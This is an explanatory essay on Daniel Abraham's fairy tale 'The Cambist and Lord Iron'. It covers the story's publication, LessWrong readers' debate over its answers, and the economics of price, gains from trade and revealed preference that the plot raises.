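# "The Cambist and Lord Iron": a story about pricing goods that seem to have no common measure

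## What is the story, and why was it recommended on LessWrong?

"The Cambist and Lord Iron: A Fairy Tale of Economics" is a 2007 novelette of about nine thousand words by the American fantasy and science fiction writer Daniel Abraham. A cambist is a dealer in foreign exchange, and Abraham's cambist, Olaf Neddelsohn, has to price three things that seem to have no price: the banknotes of a country whose money nobody trades, a day in the life of a king, and a human soul. In 2010 a reader recommended the story on LessWrong, a discussion site about human rationality, and people there then argued about whether Olaf's answers are right.

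The story is set in an invented city much like London around 1900, with an underground railway, ticker tape and a king named Walther IV. Olaf works behind a barred window at a postal authority. He chalks up the day's rates at half past seven, opens at eight, lives in a boarding house and reads men's adventure novels, his one vice. Lord Iron, whose given name is Edmund Scarasso, is a war hero with a two-hundred-room house and a fortune larger than that of some small nations. He also has a terrible reputation. A fruit seller who failed to recognise him one foggy morning is said to have been whipped nearly to death. The online magazine Lightspeed reprinted *The Cambist and Lord Iron* in 2013, and the full text is free to read there.

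Lord Iron, bored, hands Olaf, the cambist, a packet of guilders from the "Independent Protectorate of Analdi-Wat" and gives him a day to change them into sterling or risk his licence. Olaf sells them to a glassblower as wrapping paper for nine pounds and seven shillings. Six and a half months later, Lord Iron stakes both their lives on whether Olaf can work out how much of a prisoner's life equals a day of the king's, and Olaf sets it at nineteen and three-quarter hours. The following September, Lord Iron asks for the fair price of a man's soul, and Olaf answers that it is a life of humility and service.

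Olaf then offers to part with such a life, and the two men change places. Edmund takes over the window at the postal authority, where he does an adequate job and grows less haughty each month. Olaf gets the fortune, travels the world and writes adventure novels with a hero named Lord Iron.

The three tasks are connected by a remark Olaf makes while defending his handling of the guilders. "You can express anything in terms of anything else," he tells Lord Iron, and he offers the price of a horse in lemon tarts as an example. Lord Iron repeats the idea at his club, a Lord Eichan doubts it, and the two bet on it. From then on Olaf is defending the general thesis that the value of any valuable thing can be expressed in terms of any other, and the cases get harder.

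### Origin and publication

Abraham wrote the story on commission for *Logorrhea: Good Words Make Good Stories*, an anthology edited by John Klima in which every contributor worked from a winning word in the US National Spelling Bee. In Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, Abraham told Jennifer Konieczny that he picked "cambist", John Paola's winning word in the fiftieth bee in 1977, because he was reading a lot of popular economics at the time. He had come to the subject late and found even its basic ideas counter-intuitive and delightful. He recommended Charles Wheelan's *Naked Economics*, an introduction for general readers, and the economics in the story is at about the same level, covering prices, choices, and how both sides gain from a trade.

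Abraham said that he sometimes forgets how to write short stories and has to learn again, and that a three-test fairy tale gave him a familiar structure to work from. In such a tale, a powerful figure sets a humble one three tests, and the stakes rise. Olaf risks his licence in the first test and his life in the second. When Lord Iron comes to him the third time, Olaf asks whether a life is at stake, and Lord Iron replies, "Nothing so petty as that." Heroes of three-test tales pass their tests, so we can't take the listeners' acceptance of Olaf's answers as evidence that the answers are sound.

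Abraham shared the story with other writers well before it was published. In a 2008 blog post, also titled *The Cambist and Lord Iron*, the novelist Ian Tregillis recalled that Abraham had taken it to the Rio Hondo writers' workshop and read it aloud at Bubonicon, a science fiction convention, about two years earlier. Tregillis thought it was the best reading he had ever attended, and joked that he was writing an homage about a money-changer guy and King Aluminum.

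After Bantam published the anthology, several annual "year's best" volumes for 2008 reprinted the story, including Rich Horton's and Jonathan Strahan's. Worlds Without End's bibliographic entry, *The Cambist and Lord Iron*, also lists a 2010 Subterranean Press edition. PodCastle, a fantasy podcast, released Abraham's *The Cambist and Lord Iron* as an audio episode in 2009, read by Wilson Fowlie.

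The story was a finalist for two awards and won neither. Denvention 3's *2008 Hugo Nomination List* (2008) includes it among five finalists for best novelette, along with two others by Greg Egan. Ted Chiang's "The Merchant and the Alchemist's Gate" won, according to Locus' *Hugo and Campbell Winners*. Locus' *World Fantasy Awards Nominations* lists "The Cambist and Lord Iron" under short story, because those awards have no novelette category. According to SFADB's *World Fantasy Awards 2008*, the winner was Theodora Goss's "Singing of Mount Abora", which also came from *Logorrhea*.

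### Three terms from economics

Olaf's answers depend on a few ideas that he explains in plain speech and that economists have names for.

The **market price** of a thing is what a buyer will pay for it. Each of the guilder notes is marked one thousand, but that number is not a price. Olaf asked at four shops, and the best offer for the packet was nine pounds and seven shillings.

An **exchange ratio** is the amount of one good that trades for a unit of another, or that someone judges equal to it in value. If a client gives Olaf a hundred dollars and gets seventy pounds, the ratio is 0.7 pounds to the dollar. Neither good has to be money. Olaf observes that five shillings will buy a loaf of bread, a cup of wine or a cheap book of poetry, and agrees with Lord Iron that one could therefore buy bread with wine, at one loaf to the cup. His answer about the king is also an exchange ratio. It equates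 one royal day with nineteen and three-quarter hours of a prisoner's day, or about 0.82 of it.

When dollars are exchanged for pounds, the ratio records an actual trade, but no king ever swapped a day with a prisoner, so the 0.82 is somebody's judgement. Konieczny asked Abraham a playful version of the same question, which was whose day he would take in exchange for one of his own, and at what rate. Abraham chose Hillary Clinton. He thought a day as her would teach him more about the world than the next four years of his own life, while his days were calm enough to be worth something to her: "I'd be buying education, she'd be getting a vacation." Abraham starts from what each person would want from the other's day, whereas Olaf, faced with nearly the same question, consults physicians, a prison warden and the newspapers.

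A **revealed preference** is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses rather than from what the person says. To explain the idea to the judges of the wager, Olaf argues that a man who denounces embezzlement while moving money into his own accounts is not really against theft. The judges, who are all rakes, agree at once, and Olaf then applies the same rule to how people treat their own lifespans.

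### The recommendation

Alicorn, a regular contributor to LessWrong, shared the story there in a two-sentence post on 19 December 2010. She thought it might appeal to the site's readers because it presents more things than usual "in handy economic terms", and she also called it a fine piece of fiction. She wrote that its moneychanger gets out of several difficult situations through desperate efforts, using markets, revealed preferences and wealth generation. These three concepts correspond, in order, to the story's episodes about the guilders, the king and the soul.

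Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, replied the same day in one line: "Oh, bravo! True rationalist fiction, and that is very rare." He gave no reasons and didn't say whether he thought any of Olaf's three answers was correct.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, said he had linked the story before. His website hosts a scan of Abraham's *The Cambist and Lord Iron* from the anthology, with a dictionary entry for "cambist" above the title. The word can mean a currency dealer or a manual that lists the moneys, weights and measures of different countries with their equivalents. Olaf owns such manuals and searches them all afternoon when the guilders arrive, but the best he can find is an old conversion into cowry shells with the numbers missing.

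Several other commenters called the story great, and one thought it would make a good cheap film because it needs seven good actors and almost no special effects. Commenters then argued mostly about the king's day.

### Yudkowsky's standard for rationalist fiction

The phrase "rationalist fiction" already had a history on the site. In the March post *Rationalist Fiction*, Yudkowsky (2009) had asked readers where he could find novels of this kind, explaining that he did not mean stories about clever people. He gave Sherlock Holmes as an example of what to avoid, calling him "a mutant superhero" who finds the right clues as if by magic, strings together deductions that happen to be correct, and leaves the reader with nothing to try at home.

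His model was A. E. van Vogt's Null-A novels, whose hero, Gilbert Gosseyn, has trained in General Semantics, a system of thought that Alfred Korzybski devised. In *Rationalist Fiction* Yudkowsky picked out three things that van Vogt does:

1. The hero is no mutant. He has studied techniques of rationality that exist as a system and that other people in his society use as well.
2. The author tells the reader what at least some of the principles are.
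3. The author puts the reader in the hero's shoes at the moment when he uses them, and does not leave them to "triumphant explanation afterward".

Yudkowsky admitted that this was a high standard. Besides van Vogt, he could think of one writer who met it, Marc Stiegler in *David's Sling*. If he kept only the last requirement, he could add more works, such as Greg Egan's *Distress* and the Salvor Hardin episodes of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

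Olaf does well on the first two counts. He is a clerk, and other cambists across the city practise the same trade. He writes to them for help, though none replies in time. The best evidence that his skill is ordinary and learnable comes at the end, when Lord Iron takes over the window and manages, though a year earlier he had no idea what a currency exchange was. Olaf also states his three principles aloud each time, so a reader could look for other uses for them. They are that a thing is worth what it will buy, that people's actions are better evidence than their declarations, and that trade makes both parties better off.

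The story fits less well with the demand about the hero's shoes, because Abraham hides the decisive thought in each of the three episodes. In the first, Olaf wakes in the night with a shout, digs a newspaper out of the kindling and gives a triumphant yawp, and in the next scene he is at his window with the money ready. Before the wager, something stirs at the back of his mind and he grins "even before he knew why", then spends three days on errands whose purpose Abraham withholds until Olaf is standing before the judges. In the episode about the soul, a question occurs to Olaf late in the working day, but the reader learns what it was only in Lord Iron's garden. Yudkowsky had complained about explaining things afterward in this way, and it falls under the one demand he kept when he relaxed the others, so his 2010 comment is slightly at odds with his 2009 post.

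Abraham does give the reader fair clues, though. On the evening of the first task, Olaf reads three items in the paper: a missing child has been found alive, a famous courtesan's diary has been auctioned to an anonymous buyer for a record price, and the police are closing off the river quays to reduce drownings. The diary is the item he rushes back to at two in the morning. Nobody in the story explains the connection, but it is easy to infer. A courtesan's diary has no listed price either, and the way to find one is to offer it for sale. The quay closures may also be a hint, intended or not, because keeping people alive by restricting what they can do is close to what Olaf later says about prisons.

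The clue to the second answer is even plainer. On the fourth day of his week, Olaf, in despair, decides that if he must live like a prisoner he may as well eat like a king. He reflects that no amount of beefsteak will give him gout in three days. The passage mentions the king, the prisoner, rich food and the harm it does to health, about a page before Olaf uses them in his answer.

A commenter named Sideways defended Holmes on these grounds under Yudkowsky's post, arguing that Conan Doyle puts the data for the final deduction in the text and challenges the reader to make it first. Another commenter, Nebu, was less satisfied, and recalled Holmes deducing a client's trip to China from odd circular jewellery with square holes. The jewellery was Chinese coins, which Nebu would have known on sight but could not recognise from Watson's description. Abraham disguises nothing in this way, and plainly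 names details such as the auction and the gout.

He also lets the reader watch Olaf be wrong, which is perhaps the best support for Yudkowsky's comment. Olaf considers comparing what the state spends on the king with what it spends on prisons, but that would only measure the running costs of two careers. He rejects doctors' bills because twenty years lived with a cough are still twenty years of life. For the soul, he looks to Faust, who sold his for knowledge, and wonders whether he could start from the price of university tuition. The story gives his reasons for abandoning most of these ideas and leaves out only the last step. Some readers did not need that step for the soul. One LessWrong commenter found the answer "very obvious" and was surprised that anyone in the story had thought it the hard one.

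## What do the sales of the guilders and the soul show about price?

Two of Olaf's three tasks end in a trade. A glassblower pays sterling for the guilders, and Olaf and Lord Iron exchange lives. The other task, the wager over the king's day, requires only an estimate. When a trade takes place, we can ask what each side wanted and what the terms prove.

### A price for the guilders

Lord Iron's prank relies on a quirk in the code of exchange. In the text at Lightspeed, an amendment of 1652 obliges any cambist in the crown's employ to complete an exchange between the legal tenders of sovereign states within twenty-four hours or face a review of his licence. Assigning an arbitrary value to a currency also brings a review, and Lord Iron promises to fix the outcome. Nobody lists a rate for guilders, so Olaf loses if he stalls and loses if he guesses. (He may have had a legal way out that he never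 tries. The notes come from an "Independent Protectorate", and Olaf wonders in passing how a protectorate can be independent. If it can't, the rule about sovereign states doesn't cover its money.)

Instead, Olaf looks for a buyer for the notes and takes the best of four quotes, from a glassblower in Harrington Square. Lord Iron, who hadn't understood that changing money means selling it, accuses him of making up the price. Olaf asks what "worth" could mean "if not what you can purchase with it". He seems to be right on the narrow legal point, since a willing buyer had offered that price.

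Nine pounds and seven shillings is 187 shillings, at twenty to the pound. Olaf prices a loaf, a cup of wine or a cheap book at five shillings, so the packet is worth 37.4 of any of them. Abraham doesn't say how many notes it holds, but Olaf speaks of "tens of thousands" of guilders. If it holds twenty notes of 1,000 guilders each, the rate was about 2,140 guilders to the pound, and the glassblower paid more than nine shillings a sheet. That is nearly two loaves of bread for one piece of wrapping paper, presumably because he liked the colours.

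Olaf's idea of worth was respectable economics in the period the story imitates. In *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* (1875), Jevons held that value is only the ratio between the quantities of two things exchanged, and that we should never speak of one thing's value without having the other in mind. He argued that if an ounce of gold now buys more silver than before but less copper, its value has risen and fallen at once, which no intrinsic property could do.

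### From one price to every exchange ratio

Olaf claims not only that the guilders have a price, but that anything can be expressed in terms of anything else. Prices do make this easy. If a horse costs 2,000 shillings and a lemon tart costs one, a horse is worth 2,000 tarts, even if no stable would accept tarts as payment.

Among *n* goods there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own exchange ratio. If one of the goods serves as money, *n* − 1 prices are enough to work out all the ratios by division. Abraham names eight currencies that pass through Olaf's hands, from dollars to francs. They make 28 pairs, but Olaf needs only seven numbers on his slate.

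In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, the French mathematician Augustin Cournot (1838) worked this out for centres of exchange. He stated that it depends on the direct rate between two places being equal to the rate a trader gets by going through a third. Ratios taken from a single list of prices always meet this condition, but ratios that people settle by barter, pair by pair, may not.

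Suppose that in Olaf's city a loaf trades for a cup of wine and a cup of wine for a book, but a bookish baker across town gives six loaves for five books. A trader can exchange ten loaves for ten cups of wine, the wine for ten books, and the books for twelve loaves, gaining two loaves, and then repeat the trades. This is arbitrage, a profit made by trading round a circle of goods whose exchange ratios do not agree. While the mismatch lasts, a loaf is worth one book if traded through wine, but only five-sixths of a book at the baker's rate. So even when every good can be priced in terms of every other, the prices may not be consistent.

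In currency markets, exchange rates mostly do stay consistent with one another. Cournot argued that anyone with money to send will use a roundabout route if it is cheaper, and that this keeps pushing the rates back into line. In the example, books would pile up at the baker's until he offered fewer loaves for them. But this only works if traders know all three ratios and their costs are smaller than the profit. Cournot acknowledged such obstacles. Near a city, he wrote, a sack of grain can be turned into money in the time it takes to carry it to market, while the owner of a valuable picture gallery may spend his life looking for buyers.

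Price also depends on the direction of the trade. A customer can buy a loaf from the bakery for five shillings, but probably can't sell the bakery a loaf for the same amount. Olaf agrees that one could buy bread with wine, but anyone who tried would pay somebody's margin.

### What the best bid leaves out

The guilders are more like the pictures in the gallery than the grain. Olaf had one packet, four possible buyers and only a few hours to sell before Lord Iron returned. A seller in a hurry usually gets less, so Lord Iron's deadline may well have lowered the price of his notes.

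Lord Iron also never names the lowest price he would take, and since the notes were only bait for a prank, it may have been nothing. The sale shows that the glassblower valued the packet at nine pounds and seven shillings or more, but not the most he would have paid.

Olaf didn't canvass every use for the guilders. A collector of banknotes might have outbid the glassblower, and so might a traveller bound for Analdi-Wat, where the notes are presumably still money. Cournot showed that where people can ship silver freely, the value of a given weight of it cannot differ between two places by more than the cost of carrying it. By the same reasoning, if the packet would buy a house in Analdi-Wat, somebody should be willing to pay up to the price of the house, less the cost of the voyage and the trouble of getting the goods home. The voyage may cost too much, but Olaf didn't find out, and he could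 hardly have done so in a day.

Finally, a bid depends on how much money the bidder has as well as how much he wants the item. The anonymous buyer of the courtesan's diary may have been a rich man who was afraid he appeared in it. Such a man could outbid any historian, no matter how much the historian wanted to read it.

Nine pounds and seven shillings is still a correct answer to Lord Iron's demand, because he wanted sterling by the next day and this was the most that Olaf could find. The sale is weaker support for the general definition of worth that Olaf draws from it. It showed only what the glassblower would pay on one morning in Harrington Square, and a second packet of guilders would probably have fetched less, because he already had his novelty paper.

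### The soul, and wealth that comes from trade

Lord Iron gives Olaf a month to find "the fair price for a man's soul", but Olaf needs less than a day. At first he assumes that Lord Iron has a soul to sell, and he makes no progress until he asks why Satan would pay for it: "He has rights to it already." Olaf concludes that Lord Iron must be a buyer. Lord Iron admits this, says that the angels wouldn't have his soul "if I drenched it in honey", and adds that if he can't become a better man he had better become a corpse.

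Olaf had corrected Lord Iron in much the same way over the guilders, explaining that Lord Iron was selling money rather than changing it. The soul is a different case, because nobody has bid a life of humility and service for a soul, and nobody is selling one. Olaf's answer is closer to a cost, meaning what a wicked man would have to give up to become a good one, and it rests on a moral and religious view that he and Lord Iron share. Economics comes in when Olaf adds that he has such a life and would be willing to part with it.

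Olaf has already explained that wealth measures well-being, not money, and that it "is not traded, but rather is generated by trade". If Olaf wants Lord Iron's painting and Lord Iron would rather have Olaf's money, they exchange and both are better off. Economists call these benefits the gains from trade, which arise when each party prefers what he receives to what he gives up.

The lecture is hard to reconcile with what Olaf said about the guilders. Suppose the painting sells for fifty pounds. If worth is what a thing will buy, the two men have a hundred pounds' worth between them both before and after the sale, so their total wealth hasn't grown. Cournot, who insisted that wealth is exchangeable value, would have to agree. To explain why the sale was worth making, Olaf needs a second idea, how much each man wants each thing, which prices don't measure.

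The Austrian economist Menger used an example in *Principles of Economics* (1871) to distinguish the two ideas. Two frontiersmen with identical needs live far from anyone else. Farmer A has six horses and one cow, and B has one horse and six cows. For each of them, a first horse or cow has an importance of 50, a second 40, and so on down to 0 for a sixth. They swap one horse for one cow at a time.

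| Swap | Value to A of the horse he gives | Value to A of the cow he gets | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | +40 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | −20 |

B's figures are the same with the animals reversed. After two swaps each man is 60 better off, although the forest contains as many horses and cows as before. The exchange ratio is one to one both in the swap that brings the most benefit and in the one that does harm, so the gains can't be worked out from the ratio.

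### A swap needs no common measure

Menger never compares A's numbers with B's. If all of B's numbers were a thousand times larger, as if he felt everything a thousand times more keenly, the two men would make the same swaps and stop at the same point. For a single swap, Menger requires no numbers, only that the two parties rank the goods in opposite order, notice this, and are able to make the transfer.

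The ending of the story meets these conditions fairly well. Lord Iron ranks a clerk's life above his own. Olaf's ranking takes a little more inference, but Abraham prepares the reader for it. Olaf has spent years imagining foreign countries from their coins, and since the night of the wager his adventure novels have seemed contrived to him. He would rather travel than stay at his exchange window. Olaf notices that each man has the life the other prefers, and they change places. No one has to say how many units of humility equal a unit of adventure.

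The transfer is doubtful because Olaf can hand over a post but not humility, and Lord Iron, the new cambist, is haughty at first. The post does give him a place to practise humility. By Easter the girls in the accounting office have invited him to their Sunday picnic, and he seems genuinely moved.

Abraham imagined a similar trade of his own. He told Lightspeed that if he swapped a day with Hillary Clinton, "we'd both come out ahead". By his account, her day is worth vastly more than his when measured in learning, but less when measured in rest. The trade appeals to both because they measure the days differently.

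You can learn very little about price from a trade of this kind. The oddest exchange Abraham could remember making was a copy of the first issue of the comic *Sandman* for a peculiar deck of cards. The ratio was one to one, but that gives no reason to expect the next comic or the next deck to trade at it. The economist Edgeworth made the general point in *Barter and Exchange* (2018), a reissued Victorian dictionary entry: where there is no competition, you could know both parties' dispositions completely and still be unable to predict the terms.

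Suppose that Lord Iron's fortune brings in £50,000 a year, that he would give up all of it for a clerk's life, and that Olaf would have changed places for £500 a year. Any price between those two amounts would leave both men better off, and Olaf gets the highest. The city must be full of humble people who would have accepted less. By the standard Olaf set in Harrington Square, Lord Iron should have asked at three other establishments, especially because the expert he consulted about the fair price turned out to be the seller.

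In Olaf's defence, the fortune was of little use to a man set on humility. Menger describes a farmer about to pour away old wine because he lacks barrels, while his neighbour goes thirsty. Lord Iron is in much the same position, since he gives up nothing he still wants. But that means the size of what he hands over doesn't show how much he valued what he got.

### Consent, and putting prices on people

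Olaf infers that both sides gain from the fact that both agreed, but that inference is weaker if either side was not free to refuse. Olaf's own consent to the three tasks is doubtful. Lord Iron threatens his livelihood in the first, and in the second tells him only afterwards that he will die if he loses. When Olaf asks whether he may refuse the third, Lord Iron smiles, and Olaf takes that as his answer. Olaf enters the swap more freely. Lord Iron has asked only for a price, and Olaf could go home after giving one, but he chooses to make an offer. Lord Iron's consent to the swap is, if anything, less free than Olaf's, since he thinks the alternative may be death.

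In *What Money Can't Buy*, a pair of Oxford lectures, the political philosopher Sandel (1998) separated two objections to markets that people often confuse. One is the objection from coercion, which holds that a sale under severe inequality or dire need may not be truly voluntary. A peasant who sells a kidney to feed his starving family has agreed to the sale, but his situation has forced him. On this view the fault lies in the background conditions, so the objection would not apply in a fair society. Abraham's ending reverses the usual case, because the desperate party is rich and money can't relieve his need. The objection applies much better to some gossip near the start of the story, in which Lord Biethan has to settle his family's debt by sending his three daughters to Lord Iron for a week.

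Sandel's objection from corruption is that buying and selling degrades certain goods, however fair the bargain. In his example, someone who thinks prostitution corrupts human sexuality will condemn it even if the prostitute is wealthy, likes the work and chose it freely. Lord Iron raises the issue as a joke. He repeats Olaf's rule that the measure of a thing's worth is what you can purchase with it, then tells the woman on his arm, "I think he's talking about you, Marjorie." She blushes scarlet. The joke insults her by treating a price as the measure of a person, even though nobody is forcing her into a sale.

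Economists have answered Sandel in several ways. In *Money and education*, a speech he gave as governor of India's central bank, Rajan (2016) observed that we celebrate a stranger who donates a kidney to a child, so the transfer itself can't be what outrages us. He traced the unease partly to the seller's circumstances and partly to an unequal exchange, in which the seller gives up part of her body for good and the buyer gives money that may have come from a lucky stock trade. If the buyer had earned the money by selling part of a lung, Rajan thought, we might mind less. Olaf's swap does well by that test, since each man gives up a whole way of life. But the test doesn't answer the corruption objection, because Sandel can accept the gift of a kidney and still hold that selling it degrades it.

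Rajan also argued in Project Syndicate's *What Money Can Buy* that people tolerate money transactions to the extent that they think the rich came by their money fairly. This is awkward for Olaf, because Lord Iron's fortune comes with a web of blackmail and extortion. Olaf takes it over and goes travelling. Both men may gain from the trade, but Abraham mentions no payment to the whipped fruit seller or any other victim.

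In Boston Review's *Giving Economists Their Due*, the economist Herbert Gintis disputed the idea that markets make people worse. He and his colleagues ran games about fairness and trust with members of small-scale societies in Africa, Latin America and Asia, and the groups that traded more with outsiders showed stronger concern for fairness. This correlation across whole societies can't show whether selling a particular thing, such as sex or a kidney, degrades it. But it fits Abraham's ending, in which a monster becomes a better person in a job where he buys and sells all day.

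The reply that bears most directly on Marjorie comes from the philosopher Debra Satz, who pointed out in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition* that a religious person can buy or sell a Bible without supposing that the price expresses its intrinsic worth. She considered it a virtue of markets that people can trade a thing even when they disagree about what it means. The guilders are a good example, since they are money to Lord Iron and wrapping paper to the glassblower. Marjorie could likewise say that any price on her company does not express its intrinsic worth. But this defence of the market works only if price and worth differ, and Olaf had just told Lord Iron that they are the same.

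## Is a king's day worth less than a prisoner's?

Olaf's second task is to find the exchange ratio between a day in the life of King Walther and days in the life of an inmate of the crown's prison, two goods chosen by Lord Eichan. He has no glassblower to go to this time, and kings don't sell their days, so he has to infer the ratio from the way people behave. He has a week, and three gentlemen at the Club Baphomet will judge his answer. If they reject it, Lord Eichan kills both Olaf and Lord Iron. If they accept it, Lord Iron kills Lord Eichan.

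Olaf soon drops his first two ideas, the cost of keeping each man and the cost of their doctors. His reason for dropping the second is poor, since doctors affect how long people live as well as how healthy they are. He ends up relying on doctors for his most important figures.

### Olaf's argument

The case he puts to the judges, in the text at Lightspeed, goes roughly like this:

1. People's deeds show what they value better than their declarations do.
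2. Drink, rich food, idleness, chocolate and coffee all shorten life, according to the physicians.
3. The king is free to enjoy such things and does, so he trades some of his years for pleasure.
4. The prison serves plain food, makes inmates exercise every day and allows no spirits, coffee or chocolate. A prisoner can't make the king's trade, however much he would like to.
5. Those who stop a man from spending his life place a higher value on it. The prisoner's days are therefore worth more, to the degree that the prison restricts him.

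The third step is hard to deny, and Olaf tells the judges that every man in the room has made the same exchange. *Is valuing life undervaluing it*, a LessWrong post, gives a modern version in which people accept slight risks to their lives for nachos and car trips.

For the last step, Olaf asks which son we would say a father valued, the one he kept from drink and gluttony or the one he let do as he liked.

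The eldest judge doubts that prisoners outlive monarchs. Olaf says it is impossible to know, but adds that the king's father died at sixty-seven, while the oldest inmate, David Bennet, is eighty and has been in prison since he was sixteen. The evidence is weak because it compares one king with the oldest of many prisoners. A large prison will probably hold a very old man even if most inmates die young.

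### Where the number might come from

Olaf answers that a king's day is worth nineteen and three-quarter hours of a prisoner's time, or 82.3% of a day. Abraham never shows the calculation, so the one below is a reconstruction.

| Habit | Years of life it costs | What Olaf reports about the king |
|---|---|---|
| Strong liquor | up to 5 | nothing |
| Rich food | 3 to 4 | banquets daily |
| Sedentary living | up to 8 | vigorous exercise one day in seven |
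| Chocolate and coffee | up to 3 | drinks both regularly |

Together the habits shorten a man's life by 19 or 20 years. If we take Bennet's eighty years as a full life, a man with all four habits lives to about 60, and 60/80 of a day is 18 hours. Olaf's higher figure implies a loss of about 14 years.

Liquor may explain the gap. Olaf describes what the king eats and how little he exercises, but never accuses him of drinking spirits. Without liquor, the losses total 14 or 15 years, which gives 19.8 or 19.5 hours, and Olaf's figure lies between the two. This close fit could be luck. Olaf also used the warden's reports and two years of newspapers, and he spent a whole day with his abacus. Adding the losses also assumes that the harms don't overlap, but a man who dies early from rich food has fewer years left to lose to idleness.

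### Whose valuation is it?

On LessWrong, a commenter named Tesseract liked this answer at first but then decided it was incoherent. Tesseract took Olaf to be reporting how society values the two men's days: society lets the king trade life for pleasure and forbids the prisoner to, so it must care more about the prisoner's days. The comparison with the two sons supports this reading, because the father does the valuing there. Another commenter, DSimon, agreed, noting that the price of the guilders had also come from the market, not their owner.

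Tesseract then imagined a king obsessed with his health, who eats fresh fruit and vegetables while the prisoners get dry bread. He will probably outlive them. Society gives him just as much freedom as it gives Walther, so on this reading his days are worth just as little. But Olaf's number would change, because he worked it out from Walther's habits. If he had measured only what society permits, he would have had to count everything he says the king could do, such as living on butterfat and lard or playing games with raw gunpowder. A king's day would then be worth almost nothing. Olaf's argument is about what society allows the king to do, so it doesn't match a number based on what the king actually does.

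Allowing people to harm themselves is poor evidence of not caring about them anyway. Tesseract noted that society values freedom for its own sake. A father may forbid brandy to his ten-year-old son but not to his thirty-year-old son, and love them both equally. Prisons also have other reasons to ban brandy, which costs money and makes inmates hard to manage. One commenter argued that since prison is a punishment, the state counts the inmates' happiness as a bad thing. When Lord Eichan objects that the king has the finest physicians in the world, Olaf dismisses concern for the king's safety as mere talk, even though hiring physicians is an action.

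Vaniver, another commenter, read Olaf as comparing the preferences each man reveals through his actions. On this reading, the king values another day of life at 82% of what a prisoner "is forced to value" it at. This reading can account for the health freak, who would reveal a higher value and so raise the number. It has more trouble with the prisoner, because his diet reveals very little about what he wants.

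Tesseract compared the prisoner to someone who wants to sell a trumpet for $100 but finds the pawn shop closed, and argued that the owner doesn't value the trumpet at more than $100 until the shop reopens. Vaniver replied that "value" has a special sense in the story, because Olaf and the judges have agreed to infer it from actions. An owner who would normally sell for $100 but faces a $50 fine for selling will hold out for $150, and a punishment harsh enough to prevent any sale would push his revealed value to infinity. When someone objected that this would leave the owner infinitely badly off, Vaniver answered that the owner is punished only if he sells. Vaniver also pointed out that prisoners face finite penalties, since they could sneak in unhealthy food or avoid exercise, so the threat raises their revealed preference for healthy living a great deal but not infinitely.

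Vaniver's reasoning is consistent, but the extra $50 measures the fine, not the trumpet. Similarly, the prisoner's revealed value partly measures how strict the warden is. If the warden doubled the penalty for smuggling chocolate, the prisoner's days would become more valuable in this sense, even if he wanted chocolate just as much.

Nobody forces the king to eat as he does, so his choices ought to be better evidence, but they seem to support the opposite conclusion. Suppose he knows the risks and prefers 66 years of banquets to 80 years of plain food and exercise, giving up some days to make the others much better. If all years of the same kind count equally, a banquet year must be worth at least 80/66 of a plain one to him. Applied this way, Olaf's rule about deeds gives a ratio above one, with a royal day worth at least 29 hours of the plain life he turned down.

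RobinZ suggested that Olaf was measuring the fraction of a man's remaining life that he uses up in a day. This avoids the arguments about the health freak and the trumpet, since it depends only on how long each man will live. But it makes the king's day the larger one. If the king lives 66 years and the prisoner 80, a day uses up as much of the king's life as 29 hours use up of the prisoner's. To get back to nineteen and three-quarter hours, you have to invert the fraction, on the assumption that a man who uses up his life quickly must value it less, when he may just have found something he thinks is worth a shorter life.

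Tesseract concluded that Lord Eichan's question has no answer, because he doesn't specify whose valuation he means. The king and the prisoner would each name a different rate for swapping days, and both would be right. Another commenter had expected Olaf to ask people how many days of prison they would suffer to be king for a day. Their answers would at least give real exchange ratios, though probably a different one for each person.

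### Does the king want what he chooses?

The figure of 29 hours assumes that the king knows how much his banquets shorten his life, and he may not. Olaf has to visit several physicians to learn the numbers, and the judges turn sombre when he reads them out. Market prices have a similar weakness. *Philosophical Origins of the Economic Valuation of Life* notes that they reflect ignorance and irrationality as well as the distribution of income.

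The king's preferences may also change between planning and acting. The economist Thomas Schelling, in his lecture *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, discussed acts for which a person's preferences in the moment differ from their earlier ones. His examples include drinking, eating and exercising, and most of Olaf's evidence is of these kinds. If Walther resolves every morning to dine on broth but calls for the goose every evening, his dinner reveals only what he wants in the evening.

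In his essay "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected more generally to inferring preferences from choices. If we define a man's preferences as whatever he chooses, he can never choose against them, and saying that people do what they prefer tells us nothing. Sen drew attention to commitment, in which someone knowingly picks what is worse for himself because he thinks he ought to. If Walther attends a banquet every night because the ambassadors would take offence at his absence, he is giving up years of his life for duty, not pleasure. Olaf could not tell the two apart from the newspapers he consulted, which would report the same menu in either case.

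Critics of revealed preference say that it is circular to explain choices by preferences that are nothing more than choices, and that a good theory should identify causes. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replied that a theory can also explain by unifying many facts under a few patterns. On that view, Olaf's account of the king would be stronger if the same trade between years and pleasure also fitted how the king rides, travels and takes his medicine. This may save revealed preference as a way of explaining behaviour, but it doesn't answer Sen's worry about duty, and it helps little with the prisoner, who has few choices to unify.

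### A valuable life and a cheap day

When the eldest judge can't believe that a king is worth less than a prisoner, Olaf points out that the question was about their days, not the men. Lord Eichan then asks how a king can be worth more if his days are worth less. Olaf replies that the king has other things, such as the power to refuse exercise and to exchange some of his life for pleasure. An economist could add that the total value of a stock of goods differs from its marginal value, the value of one unit more or less. In Menger's example, the farmer with six horses values them at 50 + 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 + 0 = 150, while his neighbour's only horse is worth 50. Yet losing one horse would leave only the neighbour worse off.

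Vaniver made a similar distinction about the king, who doesn't treat alcohol like an assassin even though it may shorten his life by years. People can guard a life closely as a whole and still willingly give up some of its days. By Olaf's figures, a comfortable chair can shorten a man's life by eight years. The palace guards would fight anyone who tried to kill the king eight years early, but they don't take away his chair.

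So Olaf's conclusion doesn't contradict itself, but that doesn't show it is true. The farmer's sixth horse is worth little because he has five others. But Walther doesn't have more days than a prisoner, and he has fewer if Olaf is right about the banquets.

### How economists price a risk to life

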